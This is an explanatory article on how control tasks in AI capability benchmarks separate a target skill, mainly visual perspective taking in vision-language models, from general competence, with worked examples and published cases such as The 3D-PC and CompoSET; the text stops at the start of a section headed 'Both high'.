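# Control tasks in capability benchmarks: how matched baseline questions are used to tell a target skill from general competence

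## What a control task is and what it is meant to rule out

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure what AI models can do. Most benchmarks are named after an ability, such as reasoning or counting, but the score also depends on everything else a model needs to answer the questions. A control task is a second set of questions about the same material that a model can answer without that ability. Researchers compare the two scores to distinguish a lack of the ability from more ordinary reasons for failing.

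In an invented photograph, a doll sits at one end of a table and looks along it. On the table are a red mug and a blue mug, with a box between the doll and the blue one. The camera looks on from the side, so both mugs are visible in the photograph. A vision-language model (an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text) gets two questions about it. The control question is which mug is nearer the camera, and the target question is which mug the doll can see. Both have the same two possible answers, red and blue, but only the target question requires visual perspective taking, which means judging what another viewer can see (psychologists call this Level 1) or how things look from that viewer's position (Level 2).

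Suppose a model gets 55 of 100 such target questions right, where guessing would get about 50. That score alone fits several explanations equally well. The model may lack perspective taking, but it may also confuse the colours, miss the box, misread the question and pick a mug that is visible in the photograph, or give its answer in a form that the scoring program cannot parse. The low score reflects poor perspective taking only if the model sees and reads well and still cannot work out the doll's line of sight.

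A model that scores 95 on the depth question, which is the control, can find the mugs, tell their colours apart and reply in an acceptable form, so failures of that sort cannot explain many of its 45 errors on the target. The score does not show that the model noticed the box or which way the doll was facing, because the depth question requires neither. It also cannot detect a misreading of only the target's wording, such as taking "can the doll see" for "can one see". A control score is evidence only about the abilities that the control question requires. Partly for this reason, some tests have more than one control. The Rotating Figure Task in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) has one for identifying symbols and telling left from right, and another for judging lines of sight.

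The real benchmark closest to the doll-and-mugs example is *The 3D-PC* (2024), which has a depth-order task and perspective-taking tasks in natural scenes. Nearly all of the more than 300 neural networks tested approached or exceeded human accuracy on depth order. After training on the basic perspective task, some networks also came close to human accuracy on it, but they fell to chance on a version designed to limit visual shortcuts. Good depth perception therefore did not guarantee perspective taking, and a high score on the perspective task did not prove that a network had the skill. The control does not address this second problem, which needs other checks, such as asking the target question with the image removed.

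### The terms, with small numbers

The target skill is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, here Level 1 perspective taking. A model can have this skill in part, so it might work out the doll's view in 50 of every 100 pictures where it has understood everything else. The shared demands are what both questions require, such as recognising the objects, reading the question and answering in the right format. A model might meet these demands in 80 of every 100 pictures.

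Developmental psychologists have long argued about "task demands" that hide what a child can do, and Hu and Frank (2024) extended the argument to AI in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They distinguish demands from difficulty. Using larger numbers in an arithmetic test makes the arithmetic itself harder, whereas turning the sums into word problems changes what else the test requires. They tested the same ability in a more demanding way, such as having a model write out its answer, and a less demanding way, such as checking which of several given answers it rated most probable. Models scored lower on the more demanding versions, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and less training. These were open models from 2024 or earlier, much weaker than current ones, so the size of the gaps may no longer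 hold. Still, the same demand can lower one model's score more than another's.

People easily underrate such demands because they meet them without effort. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of counting: the need to count may have lowered models' scores on letter-string puzzles meant to test analogy. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 21.1% required output formats that can be difficult in themselves. They recommend measuring performance on the relevant subtasks alone and taking it into account when scoring the whole task, which is close to the control-task design.

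*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) shows how hard it is to separate a target skill from general competence without a control. In one of its tests, a search game, the model opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens. Naming a box that does not exist counted as a failure of basic skills, and reopening a box already found empty counted as a failure of the ability under test. Weaker models made more of the first kind of error and stronger models more of the second. Yet the score of GPT-5, a 2025 model, rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when text accompanied the image of the boxes, although the text added no new information about the state of the game. Haznitrama and colleagues interpret this as difficulty manipulating information the model already has. But a model that misread the grid would also reopen empty boxes and improve once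 it had the text. Asking the same model what the grid shows would help to decide between the two explanations.

General competence is the broad ability that makes some models better than others on most tasks. If model A beats model B by 10 points on nearly every test, then A's 10-point lead on the doll question is not evidence that A is especially good at perspective taking. These general differences are large. Haznitrama and colleagues found a single general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), one component accounts for 79.4% of the variance across a set of benchmarks, and in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) the figure is 90%, for 19 models on five benchmarks. Both percentages probably overstate the general factor somewhat, because they come from principal component analysis. *One Capability or Many?* points out that this method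 counts some of each benchmark's own noise as shared ability. Even if the true percentages are much lower, a ranking of models on a new test will mostly resemble their ranking on the old ones unless the designers take steps to prevent it.

The chance level is the score that random guessing would give on average: 50% with two options, 25% with four. Someone guessing on 100 two-option questions gets 55 or more right almost one time in five, so the model with 55 may have no skill. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Floor and ceiling are the regions near the lowest and highest scores where real differences between models no longer show. Three models with target scores of 51, 53 and 54 are at the floor, so we can't tell which is best. If three models have control scores of 98, 99 and 99, they are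 at the ceiling, and their scores might differ more on blurrier pictures.

Correlation across models is a number r from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. If four models score 60, 70, 80 and 90 on the control and, in the same order, 52, 58, 61 and 69 on the target, r is about 0.99, so the control scores nearly predict the target scores. If the same models instead score 61, 52, 69 and 58 on the target, r falls to about 0.15. Between established benchmarks r is usually positive, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports an r of 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, and interprets this as near independence. That interpretation is bold, since some of the paper's correlations may rest on as few as five models.

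### The additive model

The reasoning behind the design fits in two lines. Write D for what a model scores through its handling of the shared demands, and S for the effect of the target skill on its score, where S is zero if the model never fails for want of the skill and negative if it sometimes does:

control score = D

target score = D + S

Subtracting the control score from the target score cancels D. It also cancels the effect of general competence, to the extent that competence affects the scores through D. For the model that scores 95 on the control and 55 on the target, S is −40, which means the model loses 40 points because it lacks the target skill.

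This holds only if the shared demands are equal in both tasks. They are not quite equal for the doll and the mugs, because the target question also depends on the box and on the doll's direction of gaze, so a model that overlooks boxes will appear to lack perspective taking. Using the same picture for both questions helps. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses identical images for a visibility judgement, a mental rotation and a Level 2 perspective question. But a model may still need different information from the same image for each question.

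The subtraction also assumes that adding the skill leaves the shared demands unchanged. Brain researchers call this assumption pure insertion. They used to scan people during a simple task and during the same task with one mental step added, then attribute the difference between the scans to the added step. *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) argues that the assumption is not valid for the brain. In its experiment, the activity associated with recognising an object changed markedly when people also had to retrieve the object's name. The paper proposes a factorial design, in which the experimenter varies each component separately and tests whether they interact. In the mug example, one could ask both the control and target questions about sharp pictures and about blurred ones. If blur lowers a model's score by 10 points on the control and 25 on the target, simple subtraction is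 unreliable.

The additive model is also a poor approximation when models differ in how well they meet the shared demands, though it is a reasonable first approximation when they meet them about equally well. Suppose that a model must first meet the shared demands and then apply the skill, and that it guesses between two options whenever either step fails. If it meets the shared demands in 80 pictures of 100, and the skill works in half of those, the expected scores are 90 on the control and 70 on the target, a difference of −20. A second model with the same skill that meets the shared demands in only 40 pictures has expected scores of 70 and 60, a difference of −10. The second model appears to lack less of the skill, even though the two are equally good at it and neither step interferes with the other.

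### Three problems from psychology

Psychologists arrived at the design because they faced a similar problem with general competence. Chapman and Chapman (1984), looking back on their 1973 book about schizophrenia, recalled that patients tend to do worse than other people on almost every kind of task. A patient's low score on a memory test is therefore weak evidence of a problem with memory in particular. A greater deficit on one kind of task than on another is more informative.

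*Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes* (Baron and Treiman, 1980) describes how researchers compare two groups on an experimental task, which is sensitive to the ability of interest, and on a control task, which measures the other influences on the experimental task. If one group scores 90 and the other 85 on the control task, but they score 80 and 55 on the experimental task, the gap widens from 5 points to 25. This widening is called a differential deficit. Baron and Treiman list three problems to address before interpreting it as a difference in the ability. They wrote about groups of people, but all three problems also apply to AI models.

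The first problem on their list is unequal discriminating power. The experimental task may be more sensitive than the control to differences in abilities other than the one of interest. A group that is somewhat worse at everything then falls further behind on the experimental task, producing a differential deficit without any specific weakness. This mistake is easy to make when every model scores 98 on the control and scores on the target range from 50 to 90.

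Unequal familiarity means that one group is more familiar with the stimuli or the type of task than the other. A model whose training data included many puzzles about what dolls can see around boxes would do well on the target questions for that reason, and a model trained without them would appear to lack the skill because it had not had that practice. The control protects against this only if the difference in practice is the same for the target and control questions.

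The ability behind the difference may still be more general, or less general, than the one the researchers name. A model that fails the doll question might fail any question that takes two steps of inference, whether or not it involves someone's viewpoint. Or it might have trouble only with dolls, for example, and judge quite well what a person in a photograph can see. Both models would get the same pair of scores as a model that is poor at perspective taking in general, but "perspective taking" would be the wrong name for their deficits.

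### The other meaning of "control task"

In research on the internals of AI models, "control task" has another meaning, which is easy to confuse with the one above because it also involves a subtraction. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a language model's internal activity, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. If the probe does well, the property may be present in the model's activity, or the probe may have learned the task by itself from its training examples.

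Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A more complex probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its high accuracy on parts of speech was much weaker evidence about the language model.

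In probing, a low control score is good because it means that the probe cannot easily learn arbitrary labels, whereas in a benchmark pair it is a problem because it leaves a low target score unexplained. The probing sense is still in use, including in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and in work on vision-language models. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses "control task" for a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels, with no second question about the picture.

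## How the target and control questions are matched

Subtracting one score from the other isolates the target skill only if the target and control questions are equally demanding in every other respect. Two questions about the same photograph can still differ in their wording, the objects they mention and the number of steps they require. Each of these differences can lower one score but not the other, leading to a different wrong conclusion about the target skill.

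### What has to be equal

If the depth questions used sharp daylight photographs and the doll questions used dim ones, a model that does poorly on dim images would lose points only on the target questions and would appear to lack perspective taking. Asking both questions about the same images removes this difference.

The control question should concern the same objects as the target question, because a single image can contain both easy and hard objects. Suppose the target is about two thimbles seen from a doll's viewpoint, and the control is about two large mugs in front of them. A model that overlooks small objects could then fail the target even if it can take the doll's viewpoint. The control should also cover the doll, because a model that misses the doll cannot work out what the doll sees. *Beyond Recognition* (2025) uses seven questions on the same images for this purpose, ranging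 from recognising the scene to taking a viewpoint in it.

The number of answer options should match too. With two on the control and four on the target, the subtraction turns pure guessing into a 25-point deficit in perspective taking. Averages across formats mislead in the same way. In *VLRS-Bench* (2026), a test on remote-sensing images, models averaged 52.6% on single-choice questions and 47.5% on true/false questions, and the paper counts both among the formats that models handle more reliably. But a coin gets half of all ordinary true/false questions right. Where the number of options has to differ, researchers can rescale each score so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 100:

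rescaled score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

Rescaling to account for guessing turns a raw score of 55 into 10 with two answer options and 40 with four. It corrects the average but not the noise, which is greater with two options because lucky guesses are more common.

The balance of right answers also matters. If the doll can see the red mug in 80 of 100 pictures, a model that always answers "red" scores 80 and seems to have the skill. Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, describe a bias of this sort on an older benchmark of spatial prepositions. A version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, chose the right caption 92.2% of the time when that caption contained "on" and 22.3% when it contained "under". The order of the options matters too. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right image 76.5% of the time when it came first and 30.0% when it came second.

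The answers to the two questions also need to be independent. If the mug nearer the camera is the one the doll sees in 90 of 100 pictures, a model can score 90 on the target by answering the control question instead. It would seem able to take the doll's perspective when it had only judged depth.

Wording is harder to equalise, because two different questions must differ in some words. These differences can have a large effect. In *Unveiling the Mist over 3D Vision-Language Understanding* (2025), rephrasing the questions in one set about 3D scenes turned 16% of predictions from correct to incorrect. Length also has an effect. When Delisle and Perona added more description around the same key phrase, most of the caption-matching models they tested lost two or three points. So if the control is a short, plain question and the target has a long conditional clause, a model that handles long sentences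 poorly will seem unable to take a viewpoint. For the target question "Which mug can the doll see?", the control "Which mug is nearer the doll?" is a closer match than "Which mug is nearer the camera?", because it differs from the target in only a few words and also requires the model to find the doll.

The target and control questions can never require exactly the same amount of reasoning, since applying the target skill is itself a step. The depth question takes one comparison, while the doll question requires finding the doll, following its gaze and checking for a box in the way. A model that fails at any three-step question will fail the doll question too. In *Seeing Through Their Eyes* (2024), models averaged 83% on detecting objects and about 54% on perspective questions. An unknown part of that gap may come from the extra steps rather than the viewpoint. FlipSet, the benchmark in *Egocentric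 Bias in Vision-Language Models*, addresses this with separate controls for the parts of the task. But a control can also be too similar to the target. "Is there a box on the straight line between the doll and the blue mug?" has nearly the same steps as the doll question, and a model that cannot trace a line of sight will fail both. The gap then disappears, and the designer wrongly concludes that the model has no particular problem with lines of sight.

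Designers have the least control over familiarity, one of Baron and Treiman's three problems. Companies seldom publish their training data, so designers can easily mistake a lack of practice for a lack of the skill. Giving a few worked examples before each task reduces the difference in familiarity somewhat. Psychologists also match the two tasks on difficulty and reliability, so that both separate stronger from weaker performers equally well.

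### Answer formats that cost weaker models more

An unmatched answer format distorts comparisons between models, because the penalty for a more demanding format varies from model to model. Hu and Frank tested 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters and found that more demanding formats lowered smaller models' scores most. In number-pattern puzzles, they compared written answers with a choice from a list. In grammar tests, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or compared the probabilities it gave to the sentences themselves. The larger penalty for smaller models was statistically significant for the puzzles, word prediction and, only just, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for the fourth domain, trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. They tested the effect of the amount of training on only one model, OLMo 7B, at successive stages of its training.

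Suppose a benchmark has multiple-choice control questions but target questions that require a written answer. If having to write the answer lowers a strong model's score by 2 points and a weak model's by 20, this difference in format makes the weak model look 18 points worse at perspective taking relative to the strong one, even if the two are equally good at it.

Later work also finds the penalty in small models, but the ranking of formats varies across models. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 newer models on pairs of sentences that differ only in which word is emphasized. In an answer to "Who received the book?", for instance, the emphasis belongs on the recipient, not the book. Small models did much better when Pasternak compared sentence probabilities than when he asked them to judge. Several larger models did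 better when asked to choose between the two sentences, and this method gave the best result, 95.3%. Pasternak argues that models rarely produce emphasis marks unprompted, so the probabilities of sentences containing them are a poor guide. Consistent with this, replacing bold and italics with unusual random symbols hurt the probability method more than the forced choice.

Pasternak also found that choosing between two sentences generally gave better results than answering yes or no about each one, so two formats with the same chance level can still make different demands. Listing the answer options does not always help. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025), smaller models scored close to random when the prompt contained the options. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), five commercial models answered the same questions about recordings in both multiple-choice and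 open-answer form. They succeeded only in multiple choice in 19% of cases and only with an open answer in 6%.

Using the same format for the target and control questions does not guarantee that it places equal demands on both. *Beyond Description* (2025) reports that replacing multiple choice with open answers lowered models' scores far more on questions that require reasoning than on factual ones. A target task usually requires more reasoning than its control, so an open format may lower the target score more. Testing the pair in two formats would show whether the gap between their scores depends on the format.

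### The 3D-PC as a full case

Drew Linsley, Peisen Zhou and colleagues took unusual care over matching in *The 3D-PC*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They used Gaussian Splatting, which reconstructs a 3D scene from many small blurred blobs, to turn videos of everyday objects into scenes they could view from new positions. They loaded the scenes into Unity, a game engine, and added a green camera and a red ball. For every scene they made five arrangements in which the camera had a clear view of the ball and five in which it did not, then rendered 50 images along a smooth path of viewpoints. Unity stores the exact position of everything in the scene, so the right answers did not depend on anyone's judgement.

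The depth-order question is whether the ball or the green camera is nearer the viewer. The perspective question, which the team calls VPT-basic, is whether the green camera can "see" the ball. Both questions use the same 94 test images, which come from ten scenes absent from the training images. The team placed the objects to counterbalance the answers to the two questions. With perfect counterbalancing, each of the four combinations (camera nearer or farther, ball visible to it or not) would make up a quarter of the images. A network that judged only depth would then get half of the perspective questions right, the same as by guessing.

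The team tested 327 networks. It used linear probing on nearly all of them, leaving the network unchanged and training only a simple classifier on its internal representation of the image. It also fine-tuned most of the networks, training the whole network further on the task's own images. The correlations in the table are with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, which the team used as a stand-in for a network's scale.

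| | Depth order | Perspective (VPT-basic) |
|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy | 74.73% | 86.82% |
| Networks after linear probing or prompting | 15 within the human confidence interval, three better than humans | best network 53.82% |
| Correlation with ImageNet accuracy after probing | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Networks after fine-tuning | 97% above human accuracy | four at human accuracy |

These figures are a little less dramatic than the abstract, which describes people as "nearly perfect" on perspective. Most networks only approached human accuracy on depth before fine-tuning. The failure on perspective is clear, however. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini scored 52% and Claude 3 Opus 50%, and worked examples with step-by-step reasoning did not lift such models above chance. The correlations fit the idea that general competence improves depth perception much more than perspective taking, but they are weak evidence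 for it, because perspective scores clustered near chance could not have correlated strongly with anything.

The most informative result is that networks did worse on the perspective question than on the control question, while people did 12 points better on it. If the team had tested only networks, the result could have meant that the perspective question is harder for everyone. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025), by contrast, the perspective-dependent task was harder for people too, and harder still for models. That pattern may mean only that difficult tasks lower the scores of weaker test-takers more.

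The reversal alone does not prove a specific deficit, because a single general ability could drive both scores and affect the perspective task more. People, with more of this ability, might score 75 on depth and 87 on perspective, while networks, with less, might score 65 and 50. But a single ability cannot explain why at least 15 networks matched people on depth and still scored at chance on perspective. This argument depends on whether equal depth scores reflect equal 3D perception, which the team admits it could not establish. For instance, networks may have judged depth mainly from the objects' relative size, and people from which object overlapped the other.

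The matching also had gaps. The team dropped ambiguous images from the depth training set, which left 4,787 images, compared with 7,480 for perspective. The networks therefore had more practice on perspective, so the imbalance cannot explain why they did worse on it. Ten people did the depth task and 20 others did the perspective task, so some of the 12-point difference may come from who took part. The chatbots had to answer BALL or ARROW to the depth question but YES or NO to the perspective question, which was also more convoluted. Given Pasternak's results on yes/no answers, this could have lowered their perspective scores. The effect on the main finding is small, since only four of the 327 models (three chatbots and an image generator) used any text.

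The team used VPT-Strategy, the version designed to limit visual shortcuts, to find out how the four best fine-tuned networks had matched people on perspective. Its images keep the viewpoint fixed while the green camera and the ball move step by step past an object, so the line of sight is first clear, then blocked, then clear again. People scored 87% on these 100 images, though only three took part, and the best network scored 66%. Even that may be luck, since the best of 300 independent guessers would be expected to get about 64 of 100 two-way questions right. Maps of the pixels that influenced the decisions showed that the networks did locate the camera and the ball. The team concludes that the networks had learned to rely on the objects' size and position instead of the line of sight, but it could not say exactly how they used them.

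All these networks date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores do not describe current models. Later studies such as *Beyond Recognition* and *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* built their own tasks and did not repeat this one. The team's suggestion that training on static images was to blame has gained some indirect support. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026), a network trained on several views of the same scene matched people at spotting the odd object out, scoring 83.0% against their 78.9% on a scale where chance is zero. DINOv2, the single-image network that supplies its visual input, scored 28.5%. But that task tests shape perception and does not require working out what another viewer sees.

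### Keeping the question and editing the picture

The opposite design keeps the question and changes one thing in the picture. In the doll example, the designer would move the box from in front of the blue mug to in front of the red one and ask again which mug the doll can see. The wording, the options and the number of steps stay the same, so a model that ignores the picture gives the same answer both times and gets exactly one right.

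Delisle and Perona built CompoSET on this principle, using captions instead of questions. They generated 80 lifelike scenes and about 22 edited versions of each, for a total of 1,776 pairs. Each edit changes one element, such as a colour, a count or a position, and the matching phrase in the caption. On average, 8% of the pixels change, compared with about 97% in earlier benchmarks that paired different scenes. For each pair, a model that matches images with captions scores how similar each image is to each of the two captions. It passes only if both correct pairings score higher than both wrong ones, which would happen 16.7% of the time if the four scores were in random order. All 22 models of this kind had pass rates below 16.7%. The best reached 13.9%, although it had scored 49.5% on BiVLC, one of the benchmarks that paired different scenes.

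A model can score below chance without favouring the wrong pairings, so the scores don't support Delisle and Perona's conclusion that the models preferred the wrong pairings for some of the edits. When two images are almost identical, a caption gets almost the same similarity score with both. A model that rates one caption higher than the other regardless of the image then fails the pair. A model that does this on nearly every pair would score near zero, even if it didn't favour wrong pairings. Comparing the sum of the two correct scores with the sum of the two wrong ones would cancel these preferences for one caption. Pasternak scored his forced choices this way, adding up the results from both orders of the options.

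CompoSET also contains something close to a control and target pair. Some edits change the colour of one object, such as from a red tin to a blue one. Others swap the colours of two objects, turning a red tin and a blue bottle into a blue tin and a red bottle. Both require the model to detect colour, but only the swap requires it to keep track of which object has which colour. Scores on colour changes ranged from 17.2% to 52.4%, while 21 of the 22 models scored 5.8% or less on colour swaps. The comparison is unusually well controlled because the scenes and the task are the same, and the models evidently detect colours better than they assign them to objects.

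When an image generator edits a picture, it may also change something it wasn't meant to. One of the two researchers checked every candidate and discarded 22.4% of them, and an audit of 300 accepted pairs found unintended changes in 0.67%. Edits to a pose or an action changed between 21% and 31% of the pixels, more than other edits did.

An edited pair rules out explanations based on wording, format and fixed answer habits, but it does not show why a model failed. If the model names the red mug both before and after the box moves, it may have overlooked the box or been unable to work out what the doll sees. Only a control question about the box would distinguish the two. Two questions about the same image can show that the model found the objects, but the questions still differ in wording and in the reasoning they require. A designer can combine the two methods by asking both questions about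 both versions of the picture. VPT-Strategy did part of this by keeping the question the same while moving the camera and the ball, but the team reports no depth-order scores for those images. A fine-tuned network that failed there may therefore have relied on a shortcut for perspective, or it may have handled the new arrangements poorly in general.

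## What each combination of control and target results supports

Careful matching rules out some explanations before any model is tested. The control and target scores determine which others remain possible. Each score can be high, with few errors to explain, or low, with many errors or a result near chance.

### Control high, target low

When a model scores much higher on the control than on the target, as with the scores of 95 and 55 in the doll example, the usual conclusion is that it lacks the target skill. But the target question may also require something else that the control doesn't test, or the model may have the skill and not apply it.

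The Rotating Figure Task in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, from March 2026, shows how much the conclusions depend on having controls that cover every demand. Each picture shows a person in a room from above, with a symbol on the floor that becomes a different symbol when turned upside down, such as a 6 or a 9. The direction the person faces varies, so their viewpoint may match the model's (0°), be opposite to it (180°) or fall anywhere in between.

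In Control 1, the model names the symbol or the side of the image it is on. In Control 2, the model names the colour of the wall in front of the person or the side of the image the person faces. In Test 1, the model determines whether the person can see the symbol. In Test 2, it determines what the symbol looks like to the person or whether it is on their left or right. Test 3 has two symbols, and the model must identify which one is on a given side of the person and how it looks to that person.

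The table gives the percentage of right answers to the questions about visibility, colour and appearance. For the tests, the four numbers in each cell are for increasing angles between the two viewpoints, in steps of 45°.

| Model | Control 1: symbol | Control 2: wall | Control 2 without corners | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82 | 72 | 80 | 77, 79, 77, 75 | 60, 37, 33, 72 | 77, 52, 27, 31 |
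| o4-mini | 89 | 70 | 77 | 99, 81, 83, 98 | 45, 28, 32, 57 | 80, 47, 25, 28 |
| GPT-4o | 91 | 59 | 66 | 70, 67, 74, 78 | 32, 28, 34, 54 | 75, 42, 17, 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90 | 40 | 44 | 40, 60, 68, 75 | 82, 51, 21, 7 | 75, 36, 12, 2 |

Results on Control 1 were good, and part of o3's shortfall there was due to format. It scored 85% on the left-or-right version, but 11% of its replies were not valid answers, so about 95% of its valid answers were correct.

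The models did worse on Control 2. Many errors came when the person faced a corner of the room, where either of two walls could count as "in front". The researchers therefore recalculated the scores without the 21.8% of trials within 10° of a corner. The change in o3's score implies that it got only about 41% of the corner trials right. Excluding these trials is fair because the ambiguity affects only the wall question, and someone facing a corner still has a definite left and right. On the remaining trials, o3 still got a fifth of the wall colours wrong, and GPT-4o-mini got more than half wrong. The paper describes performance on the controls as strong, but this is true only of Control 1.

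GPT-4o-mini's test results are therefore hard to interpret. Its fall from 82% to 7% on Test 2 is the expected result if it always reports the symbol as it appears in the picture. It may do that because it cannot take another viewpoint, or because it cannot tell which way the person is facing and defaults to its own.

The evidence against GPT-4o is stronger. It correctly named the side of the image in front of the person in 79% of the clear trials, but at the largest angles it answered only 19% of the left-or-right questions in Test 2 correctly. If it read direction about as well at those angles, misread directions explain at most 21 of its 81 errors per 100 trials.

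Control 1 used only upright symbols, so it didn't test o3 on sideways ones. In Test 2 the symbol is upright from the person's point of view, so at 90° it lies on its side in the picture. Some of o3's drop at the middle angles may come from trouble with sideways symbols. A further control could settle this by leaving out the person and telling the model which edge of the picture to treat as the top.

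A researcher can also remove a demand that the control and target questions share, then ask the target question again. The same paper does this with the Director Task, a psychology test in which the model sees a grid of shelves and follows instructions from a director standing behind it, whose view of some compartments is blocked. When only objects visible to the director fitted the description, o3 picked the right one in 97% of trials. When a hidden object also fitted, it did so in 37%. A text version of the grid, which marked the blocked compartments in words, raised scores overall but produced a similar pattern, so poor vision cannot be the main cause of the drop.

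### When the control question changes the target answer

A model can correctly report what the person giving instructions sees and still choose the wrong object. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 12 scenes of coloured blocks in which a partition hid one block from this person, called the director. The models correctly listed the blocks the director could see in 71.3% of cases. In a separate prompt, the director told them to move, say, the largest block, and they had to name the block they would move. They were right in 12.0% of cases and usually chose the hidden block.

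When a third prompt contained both questions, with visibility first, the share of correct moves rose to 59.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each went from none of the 12 scenes to 10, and Gemini 3.5 Flash went from none to all 12, while GPT-5.4 stayed at none. The scenes and the instruction had not changed, so several models could evidently work out the right block but had not done so unprompted. Seven of the nine models also did a version in which the right block was the obvious choice from their own viewpoint. All seven got at least 11 of the 12 right, so trouble following instructions did not cause the failures.

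Twelve scenes is a small sample, however, and a larger study found the opposite effect. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used 160 scenes with numbered blocks, in which the partition always hid the largest one. The director says "move the largest block", and the model gives the number of the block it will move. One version of the prompt first asks which blocks the director can see, and the other is identical except that it omits this question. Each model answered each version five times per scene.

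Six GPT models chose the hidden block 12 to 88 percentage points more often when asked the visibility question. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 3.6% to 91.9%. Between 88% and 97% of these models' reports of the director's view were correct, so they were not confused about it. Among the other models, Qwen3.8-27B rose by 17 points, while Grok 4.6 and Muse Glimmer-30B showed no clear change. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable GPT model in the study, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies even with the question.

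This effect depends on which extra question is asked. Asking how many blocks were on the table changed the rate by at most 5.4 points in the five GPT models that received that question. The information itself also explains little of the effect, because asking four models what the director could see raised hidden-block choices by 28 to 87 points more than telling them the answer.

Guo and colleagues think that the visibility question changes how models interpret the instruction. After a question about the director's view, models may take "Which number will you move?" to be about their own view. When models were instead asked which block the director meant, asking about visibility first added at most 3.6 points on the three GPT models tested both ways in one batch. Qwen's written reasoning also fits this explanation, though written reasoning need not reflect how a model reached its answer.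 In 318 of its 334 hidden-block choices after the visibility question, Qwen recognised that the director could not see the block.

The visibility question raised GPT-5.5's right moves from 0 to 10 out of 12 in the earlier study but lowered its score from 93% to 80% in the later one. The studies used different scenes, labels and wording, and only the later one let models reason before they answered. The data do not show which of these differences matters.

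Both studies show that it is risky to infer from a low target score that a skill is absent. GPT-5.6 Terra chose the right block in 6% of replies to the combined prompt, but in 91% without the visibility question. A researcher who used only the combined prompt might conclude that the model cannot use the director's view, when the visibility question, included as a control, had stopped it from doing so.

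Control and target questions therefore belong in separate conversations. Asking the visibility question in an earlier turn of the same conversation still raised hidden-block choices by 28 to 95 points on three GPT models.

Separation does not fix an ambiguous instruction, though. The 12.0% in the earlier study came from a standalone prompt, and a model could reasonably have taken "the largest block" to mean the largest on the table. Guo and colleagues added a sentence saying that the director did not know about the hidden blocks and meant only visible ones. Fewer than 1% of replies then combined a correct report with a hidden-block choice. The added sentence makes the task clearer, but also easier, because it does part of the perspective taking for the model. The six GPT models still chose the right block in only 53% to 96% of replies, and most of their errors were choosing the visible block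 with the largest number painted on it. Those errors involve the meaning of "largest", and only another control question would separate them from errors in perspective taking.

### Both low

When a model fails both the control and target questions, the usual conclusion is that it lacks something more basic, and that the target score is not evidence about the target skill. The model may also lack that skill, but we can't tell from these two scores. Subtracting the target score from the control score is especially misleading here. In the Director Task from the Rotating Figure paper, GPT-4o-mini scored 10% when no hidden object fitted the description and 8% when one did. Its score dropped by only 2 points, compared with 60 for o3, even though GPT-4o-mini is by far the weaker model, because a score of 10% can't drop by more than 10 points.

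If a model fails the control, evaluators can make the shared demands easier until it passes, for instance by using fewer objects or a text description, and then repeat the target question with the same changes. If the target score stays low, the gap between the two scores is evidence that the model is weak in the target skill.

But a low control score can also mean that the control task was not a valid control. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) altered ten well-known optical illusions so that the illusion disappeared, then tested whether models would still label the pictures as illusions. In one, two arrows that normally only look different in length really were different. For nine of the ten, he also made plainer pictures to check that a model could compare lengths or brightness at all. Without that check, a model that labels any two lines as equal would seem to have mistaken the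 arrows for the famous illusion.

The three leading models at the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, described most of the altered pictures as illusions. To Ullman's surprise, they also reported illusions in some of the plain control pictures. When he began each question with "In the following visual illusion", their scores on both kinds of picture fell sharply. Five smaller models also failed the controls often, but they simply gave wrong answers.

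These failures support different conclusions. If a small model cannot tell which of two blocks is brighter, that basic problem is enough to explain its errors on the altered pictures. The leading models made the same mistake on the controls as on the targets. The plain pictures had triggered the behaviour Ullman wanted to isolate, so he reclassified those controls as further examples of it. This difference was visible only in what the models wrote, not in their scores. All these models are long out of date, but the same could happen with any control that resembles its target too closely. The remedy is a control less like the target, such as a photograph of two pencils with the question of which is longer.

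### Both high

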